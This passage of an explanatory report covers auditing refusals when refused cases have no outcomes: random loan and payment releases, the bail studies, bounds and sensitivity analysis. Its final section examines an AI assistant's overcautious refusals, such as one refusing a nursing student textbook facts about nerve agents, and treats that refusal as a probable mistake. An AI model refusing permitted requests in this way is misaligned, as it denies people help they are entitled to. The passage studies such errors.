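A doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. In a random release, the lender sets the propensities itself, so bad predictions add noise but no bias, provided the lender fixed them before seeing the outcomes. The method is less reliable on old decisions that involved no lottery. Kozodoi and colleagues tried an adapted version on Monedo's ordinary loan records. Its typical error in estimating the share of bad borrowers among those a model would accept was 11.7 percentage points, compared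 with 3.6 points when they ignored the refused applicants.

Neither formula helps if the system always refuses some type of case. If the lender never releases a clear miss, that group's propensity is zero and there are no outcomes to weight. The doubly robust formula then relies entirely on the lender's predictions for those 2,000 people and can't correct them. The lender could still estimate a default rate of about 6% for the narrow misses, but the rate for all 4,000 people could be anywhere between 3% and 53%.

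### How many releases the lender needs

With a propensity of 0.02 for everyone it would refuse, the lender would release about 80 applicants. If 8% of them default, the usual 95% interval runs from about 2% to 14%. That includes the break-even rate of 10%, so the lender still can't tell whether its refusals pay. But the interval excludes the 20% on which the lender based its grade. At rates between 2% and 14%, the refusals are worth something between −320,000 and +160,000, well below the 400,000 it reported. (With so few defaults, a more accurate formula gives about 4% to 16%, which leads to the same conclusions.)

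The number of releases needed for a margin of error *d* is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a default rate of 8% and a margin of 2 points, this gives a sample of 707 loans. If the lender's 20% default rate is right, each released loan loses 100 on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of losing 900 and a four-in-five chance of earning 100. If the true rate is 8%, each released loan earns 20 on average.

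| Releases | 95% interval at 8% defaults | Expected cost if 20% is right | Expected gain if 8% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% to 14% | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 707 | 6% to 10% | 70,700 | 14,140 |
| 1,443 | 6.6% to 9.4% | 144,300 | 28,860 |

With 707 releases, the interval only just reaches the break-even rate of 10%. If the sample's default rate is by chance slightly above 8%, as it will be about half the time, the interval will include 10%. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 10%, the lender needs about 1,443 releases. If it only wants to grade this year's 4,000 refusals, about 600 releases give a margin of 2 points, rather than 707, because the sample is a large part of the group.

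The lender also has to wait at least two years after the release starts to fully test its claim, because the claim is about defaults within 24 months. Early missed payments can give a provisional answer.

### Real releases

Stripe, an online payments company, has let through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked. Michael Manapat, who managed a product group there at the time, explained why in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. If a company blocks the payments its fraud model flags, the next year's data will contain little of that fraud. A new model trained on those data can perform much worse, and the company can't measure how well the old one is doing.

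Manapat illustrates the remedy with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above the blocking threshold, and the company randomly lets through 5% of them. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the model flags about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud. Without releasing the sample, the company could not have estimated the 20,000 false refusals.

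Stripe logs each payment's score, its propensity, the model's original decision and the final one. With these records, it can calculate how other thresholds would have performed, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the models in use. Stripe's first attempt to track accuracy over a rolling 90-day window produced figures that fluctuated a lot. If Stripe releases only one in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000 and can change the result considerably when it enters or leaves the window.

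Manapat also warns against releasing individual payments when a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. The company should release or block the whole checkout session, since the attempts aren't independent. Likewise, the lender should draw only once per person, so that repeat applicants don't get several chances to be selected.

For the 1,967 loans that Kozodoi and colleagues used to test reject inference, Monedo instead sampled from all applicants, including those it would have accepted anyway. Such a sample shows how a model performs on everyone who applies. A lender that only wants to grade its refusals can do so more cheaply by sampling refused applicants alone, because it already sees how its accepted borrowers repay. In Monedo's sample, 66% of borrowers were bad, with a margin of error of about 2 points for applicants as a whole and a larger one for the refused applicants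 alone.

Monedo's data also show why an auditor needs the true number of refusals. The file contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications. If applicants had come in that ratio, the refused ones would need a bad rate of about 125%, which is impossible, to bring the overall rate to 66%. The ratio in the file therefore doesn't match the mix of applicants from which Monedo drew the random sample, and weights based on the file's counts would be wrong.

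*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African lender whose senior managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender offered small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200% and rejected half of all new applicants. Loan officers sorted the rejected applications into hopeless and marginal ones. For the marginal ones, a computer then randomly displayed either "approve" or "still reject". The sample had 787 applicants, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

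The marginal loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's regular loans. This supports the managers' suspicion about applicants near the cutoff, but the experiment provides no evidence about the hopeless cases, because their propensity was zero. Karlan and Zinman also note that the size of the profit depends on their assumptions about costs and risk.

Loan officers were supposed to follow the computer's decisions but approved only 53% of the applications assigned to "approve", because risky loans could reduce their pay. This second selection meant the approved applicants were no longer a random sample of the marginal ones. Karlan and Zinman avoided this problem when measuring the effect on applicants by comparing everyone assigned to "approve" with everyone assigned to "still reject". But that comparison can't recover the default rate of the people the officers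 rejected again. If the invented lender's officers approved the same share of its 707 releases, it would make only about 375 loans, and the result would apply only to applicants the officers were willing to approve.

An auditor should therefore compare the list of random draws with the loans made, and check the number of draws. A propensity of 0.02 across 4,000 refusals should produce between about 63 and 97 releases in 95% of cases, so 30 releases would need an explanation. Released borrowers should get the usual loan terms and the usual treatment when they pay late. In the South African experiment, 98% of the borrowers received the lender's standard first loan.

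### Exploration without a lottery

A system explores when it makes a choice to learn from the result, and exploits when it makes the choice that currently looks best. Exploration doesn't have to be random. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied which applicants a large American company should interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One model chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. Another gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because interviewing them would teach the company more.

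| Who chooses | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested their models on past applications, so the models didn't affect who was interviewed. They could see hiring outcomes only for applicants the recruiters had interviewed, and used inverse-propensity weighting to estimate the rest. They also had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview, because no lottery had set it. This method assumes that recruiters didn't use relevant information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they saw little besides the résumé. Two further analyses that rely on different assumptions also favored the models. However, hiring is itself a decision by the company, and a hired applicant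 isn't necessarily a good employee. The few performance ratings available also favor the models, but they cover only a small, selected group.

A model with an uncertainty bonus can find good applicants that a cautious model would miss, but it isn't a substitute for a random release. Given the same applicants and data, it always makes the same choices, so every applicant's chance of being accepted is 0 or 1. To grade its refusals, an auditor needs a small random sample of the applicants it still turns down to be accepted anyway.

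### Choosing which cases to release

A uniform release gives every refused case the same probability of release. It is easy to check and usually best for grading refusals as a whole. Stripe instead let through more payments just above the blocking threshold and very few with the highest risk scores. Manapat reasons that the company has a limited budget for fraud it allows on purpose, and that it learns most where the model's predictions are least certain.

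Concentrating releases near the threshold makes the overall grade less precise. In the lender's example, releasing 200 narrow misses and 40 clear misses gives an overall margin of error of about 4.9 points, while releasing 120 of each gives 3.4 points. But the larger sample of narrow misses shows more clearly whether the lender should move its cutoff. At a default rate of 6%, refusing the narrow misses costs the lender 80,000 a year, while the clear misses break even. The lender should decide in advance whether it wants to grade all its refusals or improve its cutoff.

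*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates several ways to choose exploratory loans. One picks applicants at random from a range where the model is uncertain, another favors those more likely to repay, and a third draws only from applicants whose confidence interval includes the cutoff, until the budget runs out. The simulated lender then trains its model on all repayments together. That may be enough to improve the model, but to grade its refusals a lender must also record each applicant's probability of being chosen.

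Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers who always investigate the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes selecting claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk. In its simulations, selecting claims this way revealed the true pattern over time. Data for testing the strategy on real claims are hard to find because someone would first have to investigate a random sample of claims.

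Owners can also limit the damage from each release. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) controls how far below the cutoff a lender explores and how often. It also suggests cheaper tests, such as a very small loan or a credit card with a low limit. If the invented lender made its 707 releases at a tenth of the usual loan size, the expected cost at a 20% default rate would fall from 70,700 to 7,070. But some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one, so small loans may make the refused applicants look safer than they are.

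A severity cap excludes cases in which a mistake would be too costly, such as very large loans. Those cases have no chance of being released, so the grade should cover only refusals below the cap. The owner should set the cap before drawing the sample, because removing cases afterwards would mean the sample is no longer random.

### When to stop

A lender that stops its trial after a run of bad results will overestimate the default rate, which is another example of the hot stove effect. Even a simple loss limit has this problem. If the lender stops at the tenth default, and that happens on the 125th loan, the obvious estimate is 10/125, or 8%. Estimates made this way are slightly too high on average, because the trial always ends on a default. The unbiased estimate is 9/124, or 7.3%. A simpler approach is to fix the number of releases in advance, or to set the propensities so that the expected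 loss stays within the budget.

Mathematical work on selective labels asks how long a lender should keep accepting people in order to learn. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a group of applicants whom the lender can't tell apart. A repaid loan is worth 1 − *c*, a default costs *c*, and a refusal is worth nothing, so the lender breaks even when a share *c* of borrowers repays. For the invented lender, *c* is 0.9. The value of the best policy satisfies

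*V*(*n*, *s*) = max{0, *s* − *c* + *γ*[*s* *V*(*n* + 1, *s*⁺) + (1 − *s*) *V*(*n* + 1, *s*⁻)]}

Here *s* is the estimated repayment rate after *n* outcomes, counting any prior evidence. *s*⁺ is the new estimate if the next borrower repays, and *s*⁻ is the new estimate if they default. *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The zero is the value of refusing everyone from now on. The rest is the expected result of the next loan plus the discounted value of deciding again with better information.

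That second part can justify a loan that is expected to lose money. Suppose a new group of applicants is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 80% or 95%. The average is 87.5%, so each loan is expected to lose 25, and a trial of 100 loans is expected to lose 2,500. The trial will almost always reveal which rate is correct. If it is 95%, each later loan earns 50 on average, so the next 1,000 loans bring in about 50,000. There is an even chance of this, so the trial is worth about 25,000, ten times its expected cost. Once the lender knows the rate, it has no reason to lend at a loss.

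In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) proves that the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter. As more outcomes are observed, the estimated repayment rate needed for acceptance rises toward *c*. Wei extends this to applicants with different characteristics by running a separate policy for each type, or by using a classifier when there are too many types. In tests on synthetic and real data, the policies with separate types consistently earned more than the alternatives.

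An auditor can't rely on this policy alone, because it isn't random and never resumes accepting a group once it stops. That makes sense in Wei's model, where a group's repayment rate never changes. Real repayment rates change with the economy, so a lender that stopped lending to a group five years ago may be relying on an outdated rate. Wei's result also depends on valuing the future less than the present. If the lender cares equally about all future applicants, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance, because what the lender learns can improve its decisions indefinitely. Permanently accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse is a practical compromise, and it gives the auditor current outcomes every year.

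### Objections to random release

Owners often object to the cost. For the invented lender, 707 releases could cost almost a quarter of its 300,000 annual profit. But even if the lender's estimate is right, the first 80 would cost only 8,000, or 2% of the 400,000 it claims its refusals are worth. It can spread further releases over several years. If the true default rate is 8%, the releases earn money and the lender discovers an annual loss of 80,000.

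A debt-collection simulation in *JUBILEE* (2026) also suggests that exploration can reduce a policy's performance only slightly. Randomising 8% of decisions over nine months reduced the score the policy was meant to maximise by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another. That score isn't cash collected, and losses differ between kinds of decision, so an owner would need to estimate the effect using its own losses.

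Another objection is that people with identical applications shouldn't get different answers because of a lottery. Wei acknowledges this concern but adds that a policy that tightens over time is also unfair, because early applicants get the benefit of the doubt and later ones don't. A lottery among refused applicants at least gives some of them a chance, and it takes nothing from those the lender would accept anyway unless loans or interview slots are limited. Fixed rules can be unfair too. In the model behind *Adaptive Bounded Exploration*, a lender that never explores can set its cutoff too high and accept too few members of minority groups.

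Loans can harm borrowers. Those who default can damage their credit records, and at an annual rate of 200% they can owe a lot. For this reason, Karlan and Zinman followed the South African applicants. Six to twelve months later, those assigned to "approve" were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and reported less hunger, but they did worse on measures of stress and depression. After 15 to 27 months, the loans hadn't lowered their credit scores. These results are averages, so some borrowers may still have been seriously harmed.

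The lender in South Africa didn't tell applicants that chance played a part in its decisions. A lender could instead tell all applicants that it approves some applications by lottery, but not which ones. That would respect applicants more and keep released borrowers from behaving differently because they know they are being tested. The lender could also forgive part of the debt if a released borrower defaults, but only if borrowers don't know this in advance, since knowing could change how they repay.

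Sometimes the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision. When a payment made with a stolen card goes through, the merchant usually loses the money, so a payment company that releases suspicious payments as a test should reimburse merchants. But money can't make up for some harms. If a court randomly released defendants it considered violent, one of them could injure a stranger, and no gain in knowledge would justify that. The court could still randomly release some defendants accused of minor offences, but for the others it would have to use judges' past decisions to estimate what would have happened if they had been released.

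## Estimating refused outcomes when random release is impossible

A court that can't release violent defendants by lottery still has useful records, because some judges release more people than others. A lender has similar records if its loan officers, branches or software versions differ in strictness. If a lenient decision-maker accepted a case that a strict one would have refused, the records include the outcome. An auditor can use these outcomes to grade refusals, but the grades depend on assumptions that a lottery would make unnecessary.

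### Contraction, step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which estimates how often a new policy would fail:

1. Among decision-makers who receive comparable cases, find the one who accepts the largest share.
2. Take the cases this person accepted, since all of them have outcomes.
3. Rank these cases by risk with the policy under test. Remove the riskiest until the rest make up the share of the caseload that the policy would accept.
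4. Count the bad outcomes among the remaining cases and divide by the whole caseload.

Suppose the invented lender has two versions of its model, and a lottery sends 10,000 applicants to each. Version A, the model used so far, accepts 60% of its applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default. Version B accepts 80%, and 5.6% of those borrowers default, or 448 of 8,000. The auditor scores those 8,000 with version A and removes the 2,000 with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 6,000 include 300 defaulters, or 3% of the 10,000 applicants, which matches version A's own record.

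To grade version A's refusals, the auditor needs the 2,000 removed borrowers, because version A would have refused them. They account for the other 148 defaults, a rate of 7.4%. That is below the break-even rate of 10%, so these loans earned 26 each on average, and refusing 2,000 such applicants costs the lender 52,000. (Version B ranks applicants differently, so these 2,000 are a mixture of the narrow and clear misses from the release example.)

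With 2,000 observed loans, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, so the default rate is clearly below break-even. An auditor who can't run version A on version B's applicants must compare totals instead. Version B made 2,000 more loans and had 148 more defaults, which again gives 7.4%, but the margin is now about 2.6 points, so the interval just reaches 10%. Keeping old models runnable therefore makes an audit considerably more precise.

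The method also needs a lenient decision-maker with a large caseload. If version B had processed only 500 applicants, version A would have refused about 100 of the borrowers B approved, and the margin would be about 5 points.

### What has to be true for this to work

The two groups of applicants must be alike. If version B served the branches in a richer part of the country, its extra borrowers might default at 7.4% while similar-looking applicants elsewhere defaulted at 11%. The lottery in the example rules this out. Courts often come close to a lottery when they assign cases to whichever judge is on duty.

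Version B must also accept everyone version A would accept. Suppose it refused 300 of those people. Contraction would replace them with the next-safest 300 of version B's borrowers and might still give a default rate of 5%. But nobody knows whether the 300 refused people would have defaulted. If 280 of the other 5,700 people version A would accept defaulted, version A's true default rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 9.7%.

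Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make this criticism in general terms. They say that contraction returns a single point from the "identified set", the set of all values that fit the data. They also think it unlikely that a lenient judge accepts everyone a stricter one would, because judges differ in more than strictness. With software, the auditor can check whether version B accepts everyone version A accepted by running B on those applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic for the same kind of problem.

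Even if both assumptions hold, contraction provides no information about the 2,000 applicants that both versions refuse. The true default rate for all 4,000 refused applicants in this example is 8%, which would put these 2,000 at 8.6%, but the lender can't see that and can't rule out a rate of 3% or 60%.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether a machine-learning model could decide better than judges whom to jail before trial. They used pretrial records from New York City, where cases reach judges almost at random and judges differ in leniency. They could therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how some of those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

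In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. A court couldn't have both reductions in full, because they are two uses of the same improvement.

The figures depend partly on outcomes that nobody observed. To keep the jailing rate constant while choosing different people, the model has to release some defendants whom judges jailed. The lenient judges' records help estimate what some of these defendants would have done, but no record shows this for defendants whom even lenient judges jailed.

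Judges also know things that aren't in the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares court data from Harris County, Texas, with the reasons that judges wrote down. Some discrepancies were mistakes on forms, such as a defendant who appeared to receive two incompatible types of bond at one hearing. Others arose because the database didn't cover crimes committed outside the county. In other cases, the judge had learned something at the hearing. One judge described in written notes how a defendant had repeatedly attacked his wife and called him a danger to her, but the data had no column for these details.

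This matters for contraction because the lenient judge has already used that knowledge. If even that judge jails the violent husband, he never enters the group on which researchers test the model, so rating him low-risk doesn't count against the model. Contraction therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the lenient judge. A lender has the same problem if version B's staff reject suspicious applications by hand before the model's decision takes effect.

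But a judge's extra information isn't always useful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, points out that judges also respond to irrelevant signals. An auditor who finds that staff overrode a model should check how those cases turned out, where possible, before assuming that the staff knew better.

Another objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the model predicts. If a judge jails someone to prevent violence and the model predicts missed court dates, following the model can reduce missed court dates but prevent less violence than the judge would. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results answer the objection well for aims that appear in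 the records, but they can't settle whether the judges were protecting someone from harm that nobody reported.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the cutoff

Later work does not require knowing exactly how a decision-maker weighs different harms. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) derives a test for whether someone's decisions could come from accurate predictions at all.

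Suppose a loan officer lends to restaurant owners, 12% of whom default, and refuses many taxi drivers. A more lenient colleague has lent to nearly all comparable taxi drivers. The colleague's records show that at most 9% of the drivers the first officer refused would have defaulted, even if everyone the colleague refused would have defaulted too. This can't happen if the first officer predicts accurately and wants to avoid defaults. Wherever the cutoff lies, such an officer would accept only people whose risk is below it and refuse only people whose risk is above it, so the accepted group couldn't have the higher default rate. Private information doesn't change this, because it only helps the officer sort people more accurately.

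The officer could still have a reason to favor restaurant owners that has nothing to do with default, such as a larger profit on their loans. The test therefore requires the auditor to list in advance which characteristics may matter to the officer for reasons other than default. If occupation is on the list, the auditor can compare applicants only within an occupation. Each added characteristic narrows the comparisons further and makes mistakes harder to find.

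UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied this approach to the New York City data from the earlier bail study and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court. This is a lower bound because judges can pass the test and still predict badly. The result supports the earlier finding that judges could improve, but it doesn't show that any particular model would do better.

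Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate the average misconduct risk of all defendants of each race, including those who stayed in jail. They attribute two thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants to disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates.

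One method extrapolates from judges with different release rates to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the lending example, defaults equal 3% of all applicants when the lender accepts 60%, and 4.48% when it accepts 80%. A straight line through those points gives 5.96% when it accepts everyone. This assumes that the last fifth of applicants would default at the same 7.4% rate as the fifth before them. More versions of the lending system with different acceptance rates would show whether the trend is straight, but extrapolating to full acceptance would still be a guess unless one version accepted almost everyone.

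### Cases that everybody refuses

None of these comparisons can estimate outcomes for cases that nobody accepts, a limit De-Arteaga and colleagues identified. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for pretrial release, so moving the case to another judge wouldn't show how that person would behave if released.

The auditor can at least find out how many refusals have this problem. A model that predicts acceptance rather than default has no missing labels, because the file contains a decision for every applicant. If the model gives a group almost no chance of acceptance by any officer, the auditor should report the group's size and leave its refusals ungraded.

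De-Arteaga and colleagues propose another use for such a model, treating the experts' agreement as the answer. When the estimated chance of acceptance is below a small limit, they fill in the outcome the experts expected. They tried a limit of 5% on data from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days.

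On the real data, the added labels made no difference to the overall ranking of cases, partly because the model found few reports that workers would almost certainly screen out. The researchers also tested a version with partly artificial labels, in which the experts were always correct when they confidently screened out a case. A model trained only on investigated reports did poorly there, but this didn't show up in the original test data. The added labels helped, as expected, since the researchers had set the labels to match the experts' confident decisions.

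This can be a sensible way to train a model if the experts are reliable, but it's useless for grading the experts because it counts every unanimous refusal as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves warn that people may agree because they share a misconception. In their follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the proposed approach did best in every simulation under selective labels except the one representing its failure mode.

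### When the system has no colleagues

Many automated systems make all of an organisation's decisions, so there are no records from a more lenient decision-maker to use. An auditor should instead look for periods when the same system refused fewer comparable cases. These can occur when owners replace models, move thresholds, run pilots in one region or switch to simpler rules during outages. The release notes and incident log may be more useful than the loan file for finding these periods.

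Suppose the lender used version B for three months and then went back to version A. At the usual volume, version B would have handled 2,500 applicants and accepted about 500 whom version A would have refused. If 7.4% of those 500 defaulted, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points, so even the top of the range, 9.7%, would be just below break-even.

The main risk is that something else changed at the same time. A lender might loosen its cutoff because the economy is improving, or advertise the change and attract different applicants. The auditor can test for this by looking at the people whom both versions accept. If their default rate was 5% before, during and after the change, conditions probably stayed similar. If it rose to 7% during the three months, the auditor can't attribute the defaults of the extra 500 to their own riskiness alone.

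Outages can come closer to random release, because server failures don't usually depend on who is applying. But they are short. The lender receives about 27 applications a day, so a day-long outage that made it accept everyone would add about 11 borrowers whom its model would have refused. A payment company could gain thousands of outcomes in an hour, but they would be less representative if fraudsters noticed that the filter was down.

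Even a cutoff that never moves provides some information about refused applicants. Suppose accepted applicants just inside the cutoff default at 6%. If risk rises smoothly with the score and the lender would treat both groups alike once they had a loan, applicants just outside should default at close to 6% too, and the cutoff is too strict. The lender can infer little from this about applicants far from the cutoff.

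Staff can complicate these comparisons when they can overrule the system. Albright (2024) studied a June 2011 rule change that gave bail judges an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others, depending on a risk-score cutoff. For defendants near the cutoff, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%, though the effect varied between decision-makers. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A lender that moves its cutoff may therefore change how its officers use their discretion, and the extra borrowers it gains will depend partly on the officers' choices.

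Some refused outcomes can be observed later. A prisoner who is denied parole usually leaves when the sentence ends, and researchers can then see whether that person commits another crime. But the extra years in prison may have changed whether the person reoffends, so this isn't exactly the outcome that the parole board prevented.

### Worst-case bounds

If no comparison is available, an auditor can still calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for missing outcomes. Accepting all 4,000 refused applicants would have earned the lender 400,000 if they had all repaid and lost it 3,600,000 if they had all defaulted, so the true figure lies between these two amounts.

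The range includes the lender's claim that its refusals are worth 400,000, so it can't refute the claim. It does show how little the lender's records support it. To narrow the range, the auditor has to add assumptions or outcomes:

| What the auditor uses | Lowest profit from accepting all 4,000 | Highest profit |
|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | −3,600,000 | +400,000 |
| Refused applicants default at least as often as accepted ones | −3,600,000 | +200,000 |
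| Version B's outcomes for 2,000 of them | −1,748,000 | +252,000 |
| Version B's outcomes, and the other 2,000 default at least as often | −1,748,000 | +104,000 |

The second row assumes that the refused would default at least as often as accepted borrowers, whose default rate is 5%, so lending to them would have earned at most 50 per loan. Most lenders would accept this assumption because their model is meant to refuse riskier people, but it would fail if officers turned away a safe group out of prejudice. The assumption limits the profit lost by refusing but doesn't change the lower end of the range, where every refused applicant defaults. Nobody believes that would happen, but the repayment records can't rule it out.

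Version B's outcomes halve the range without any assumption about the other 2,000 people. In the last row, the auditor assumes those 2,000 would default at 7.4% or more, so accepting them would earn at most another 52,000.

Wide bounds can still support a firm conclusion if the auditor compares policies instead of grading one. Suppose the lender considers switching from version A to version B, and both refuse the same last 2,000 applicants. Their unknown outcomes leave a range of two million on the total, but they affect both policies equally. The switch therefore gains 52,000 in this sample whether those applicants would all have repaid or all defaulted.

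*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a related idea to examine fairness. Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' acceptance rates are. If the data show that the current algorithm is not among the best possible, they can construct a single replacement that is better whatever the missing outcomes are, without assuming anything about why they are missing. The work is preliminary, and they are still developing software and applications to real data.

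To get a single estimate from such data, they assume that outcomes are "missing at random". For the lender, this means refused applicants would default as often as accepted applicants with the same file. Re-weighting relies on much the same assumption.

### How much hidden difference the grade can survive

Sensitivity analysis falls between worst-case bounds and a single estimate. The auditor starts from the missing-at-random assumption, then assumes increasingly large differences between refused and accepted applicants and records how the grade changes.

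One common way to measure that difference uses odds. At a default rate of 5%, the odds of default are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Let Γ (gamma) be the largest factor by which the odds for refused applicants may exceed those for comparable accepted ones. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden difference. To keep the example simple, treat all accepted borrowers as comparable and assume that refused applicants are no safer than they are. The refusals are then worth at least −200,000, and at most the following:

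| Γ | Highest default rate among the refused | Highest value of the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −200,000 |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | −107,000 |
| 2 | 9.5% | −19,000 |
| 2.11 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 13.6% | +145,000 |
| 4.75 | 20.0% | +400,000 |

The refusals can save the lender money overall only if Γ is above 2.11. To justify the reported 400,000, the lender would have to argue that refused applicants have almost five times the odds of default. The 8% in the example corresponds to a Γ of about 1.65. With a table like this, credit experts can discuss which values of Γ are plausible instead of relying on a single number in a spreadsheet.

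Rambachan and colleagues instead set limits on the difference in default probability itself. These limits can vary with the applicant's characteristics and can come from other evidence, such as the assignment of cases to different officers or repayment of other debts. They tested this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. The bank also lacked outcomes for people who turned down an offered loan, so part of the selection came from the applicants.

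Their results, including which applicants looked risky, changed considerably with the assumed difference. When they ignored hidden differences, a benchmark credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income people than for lower-income people. They reported a "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden difference at which this gap could disappear. The corresponding number for the invented lender's claim that its refusals make money is 2.11, but this claim fails below that level.

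An auditor can't learn the right Γ from the loan file. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) criticizes all sensitivity methods on these grounds, since each needs a parameter that ordinary records can't identify. An owner who picks Γ after seeing the table can therefore choose the grade, much as the lender did with its 20%. The auditor should ask for the whole table rather than a single row.

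The 2,000 people whom version B accepted and version A would have refused had 1.5 times the odds of default of version A's own borrowers. The odds for the 2,000 people whom both versions refuse are still unknown, but the lender can compare any assumption about them with this observed group. For version A's refusals to break even overall, the unobserved 2,000 would have to default at 12.6%, which is 1.8 times the odds in the observed group. For the refusals to be worth 400,000, the unobserved 2,000 would have to default at 32.6%, or about six times those odds. The first rate is possible, but the lender would need strong evidence for the second, such as proof that version B's model detects fraud.

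Systems that make a series of decisions about the same case are much harder to check this way. A lender might review a customer's credit limit every month, and something missing from the file could influence each review. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the bounds widen exponentially with the number of decisions. If Γ is 1.5 at each of 12 monthly reviews, the factors multiply to about 130. The survey describes tests on sepsis treatment in intensive care and on a trial with autistic children. The researchers could still tell which policy was better at values of Γ above 5 if hidden information could affect only one chosen decision, but the bounds became uninformative at about 1.5 if it could affect every decision. An auditor of such a system should therefore pick the one decision where hidden information is most likely and explain why the file is complete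 enough for the others.

Manski's bounds are harder to apply to trading filters because they need an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. A loan either earns 100 or loses 900, but a rejected token whose price nobody logged could have risen fiftyfold or more, so there is no limit to what the refusal might have cost. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds* develops bounds for such outcomes without a parameter like Γ, but recovering the missing prices from the exchange's records will usually be easier.

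## Judging an AI assistant's refusals

For most of an AI assistant's refusals, no later event shows whether refusing was right. People have to judge the requests instead, because even letting some through at random wouldn't settle the question. An auditor can check who those people are, what they saw and how often they agreed.

### Getting labels from people who know the field

Raters need a written standard, because a refusal can be right under one standard and wrong under another. Suppose an assistant refuses to tell a nursing student how nerve agents affect breathing. The refusal is a mistake if raters judge it by the student's purpose, but the assistant couldn't have told the student apart from a poisoner sending the same question. It is fairer for raters to consider whether the assistant should answer everyone who might plausibly send that question, since this uses only what the assistant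 could have known. The refusal is probably still a mistake by that standard, because the answer is in any pharmacology textbook and nearly everyone who asks has an innocent reason.

A toxicologist can tell textbook material from details that would help a poisoner, while a layperson may react to the words "nerve agent". Human raters, like a model that reviews refusals, shouldn't see the system's decision, so the batch has to mix refused requests with answered ones.

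At least two raters should label each request independently. Suppose the batch contains 200 refused requests. Both raters say that the assistant should have answered 120 of them and should have refused 40, and they split evenly over the other 40. They agree on 80%, but some of that is luck. Each rater says "answer" 70% of the time, so they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

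κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is modest. The auditor should report that between 60% and 80% of the refusals were false, depending on how the 40 disputed ones are counted.

Language models cost less than human raters, but their ratings can differ a lot from people's. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared three AI judges with one human on 96 answers to politically sensitive questions. The AI judges chose the same category as the human, out of eight, only 54% to 57% of the time, and they reported political evasion two to three times as often as the human did. Frank considers the AI judges adequate for coarse sorting. The study had only one human rater, so it did not measure how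 often two people would classify these answers the same way.

### One count of refusals, several rates

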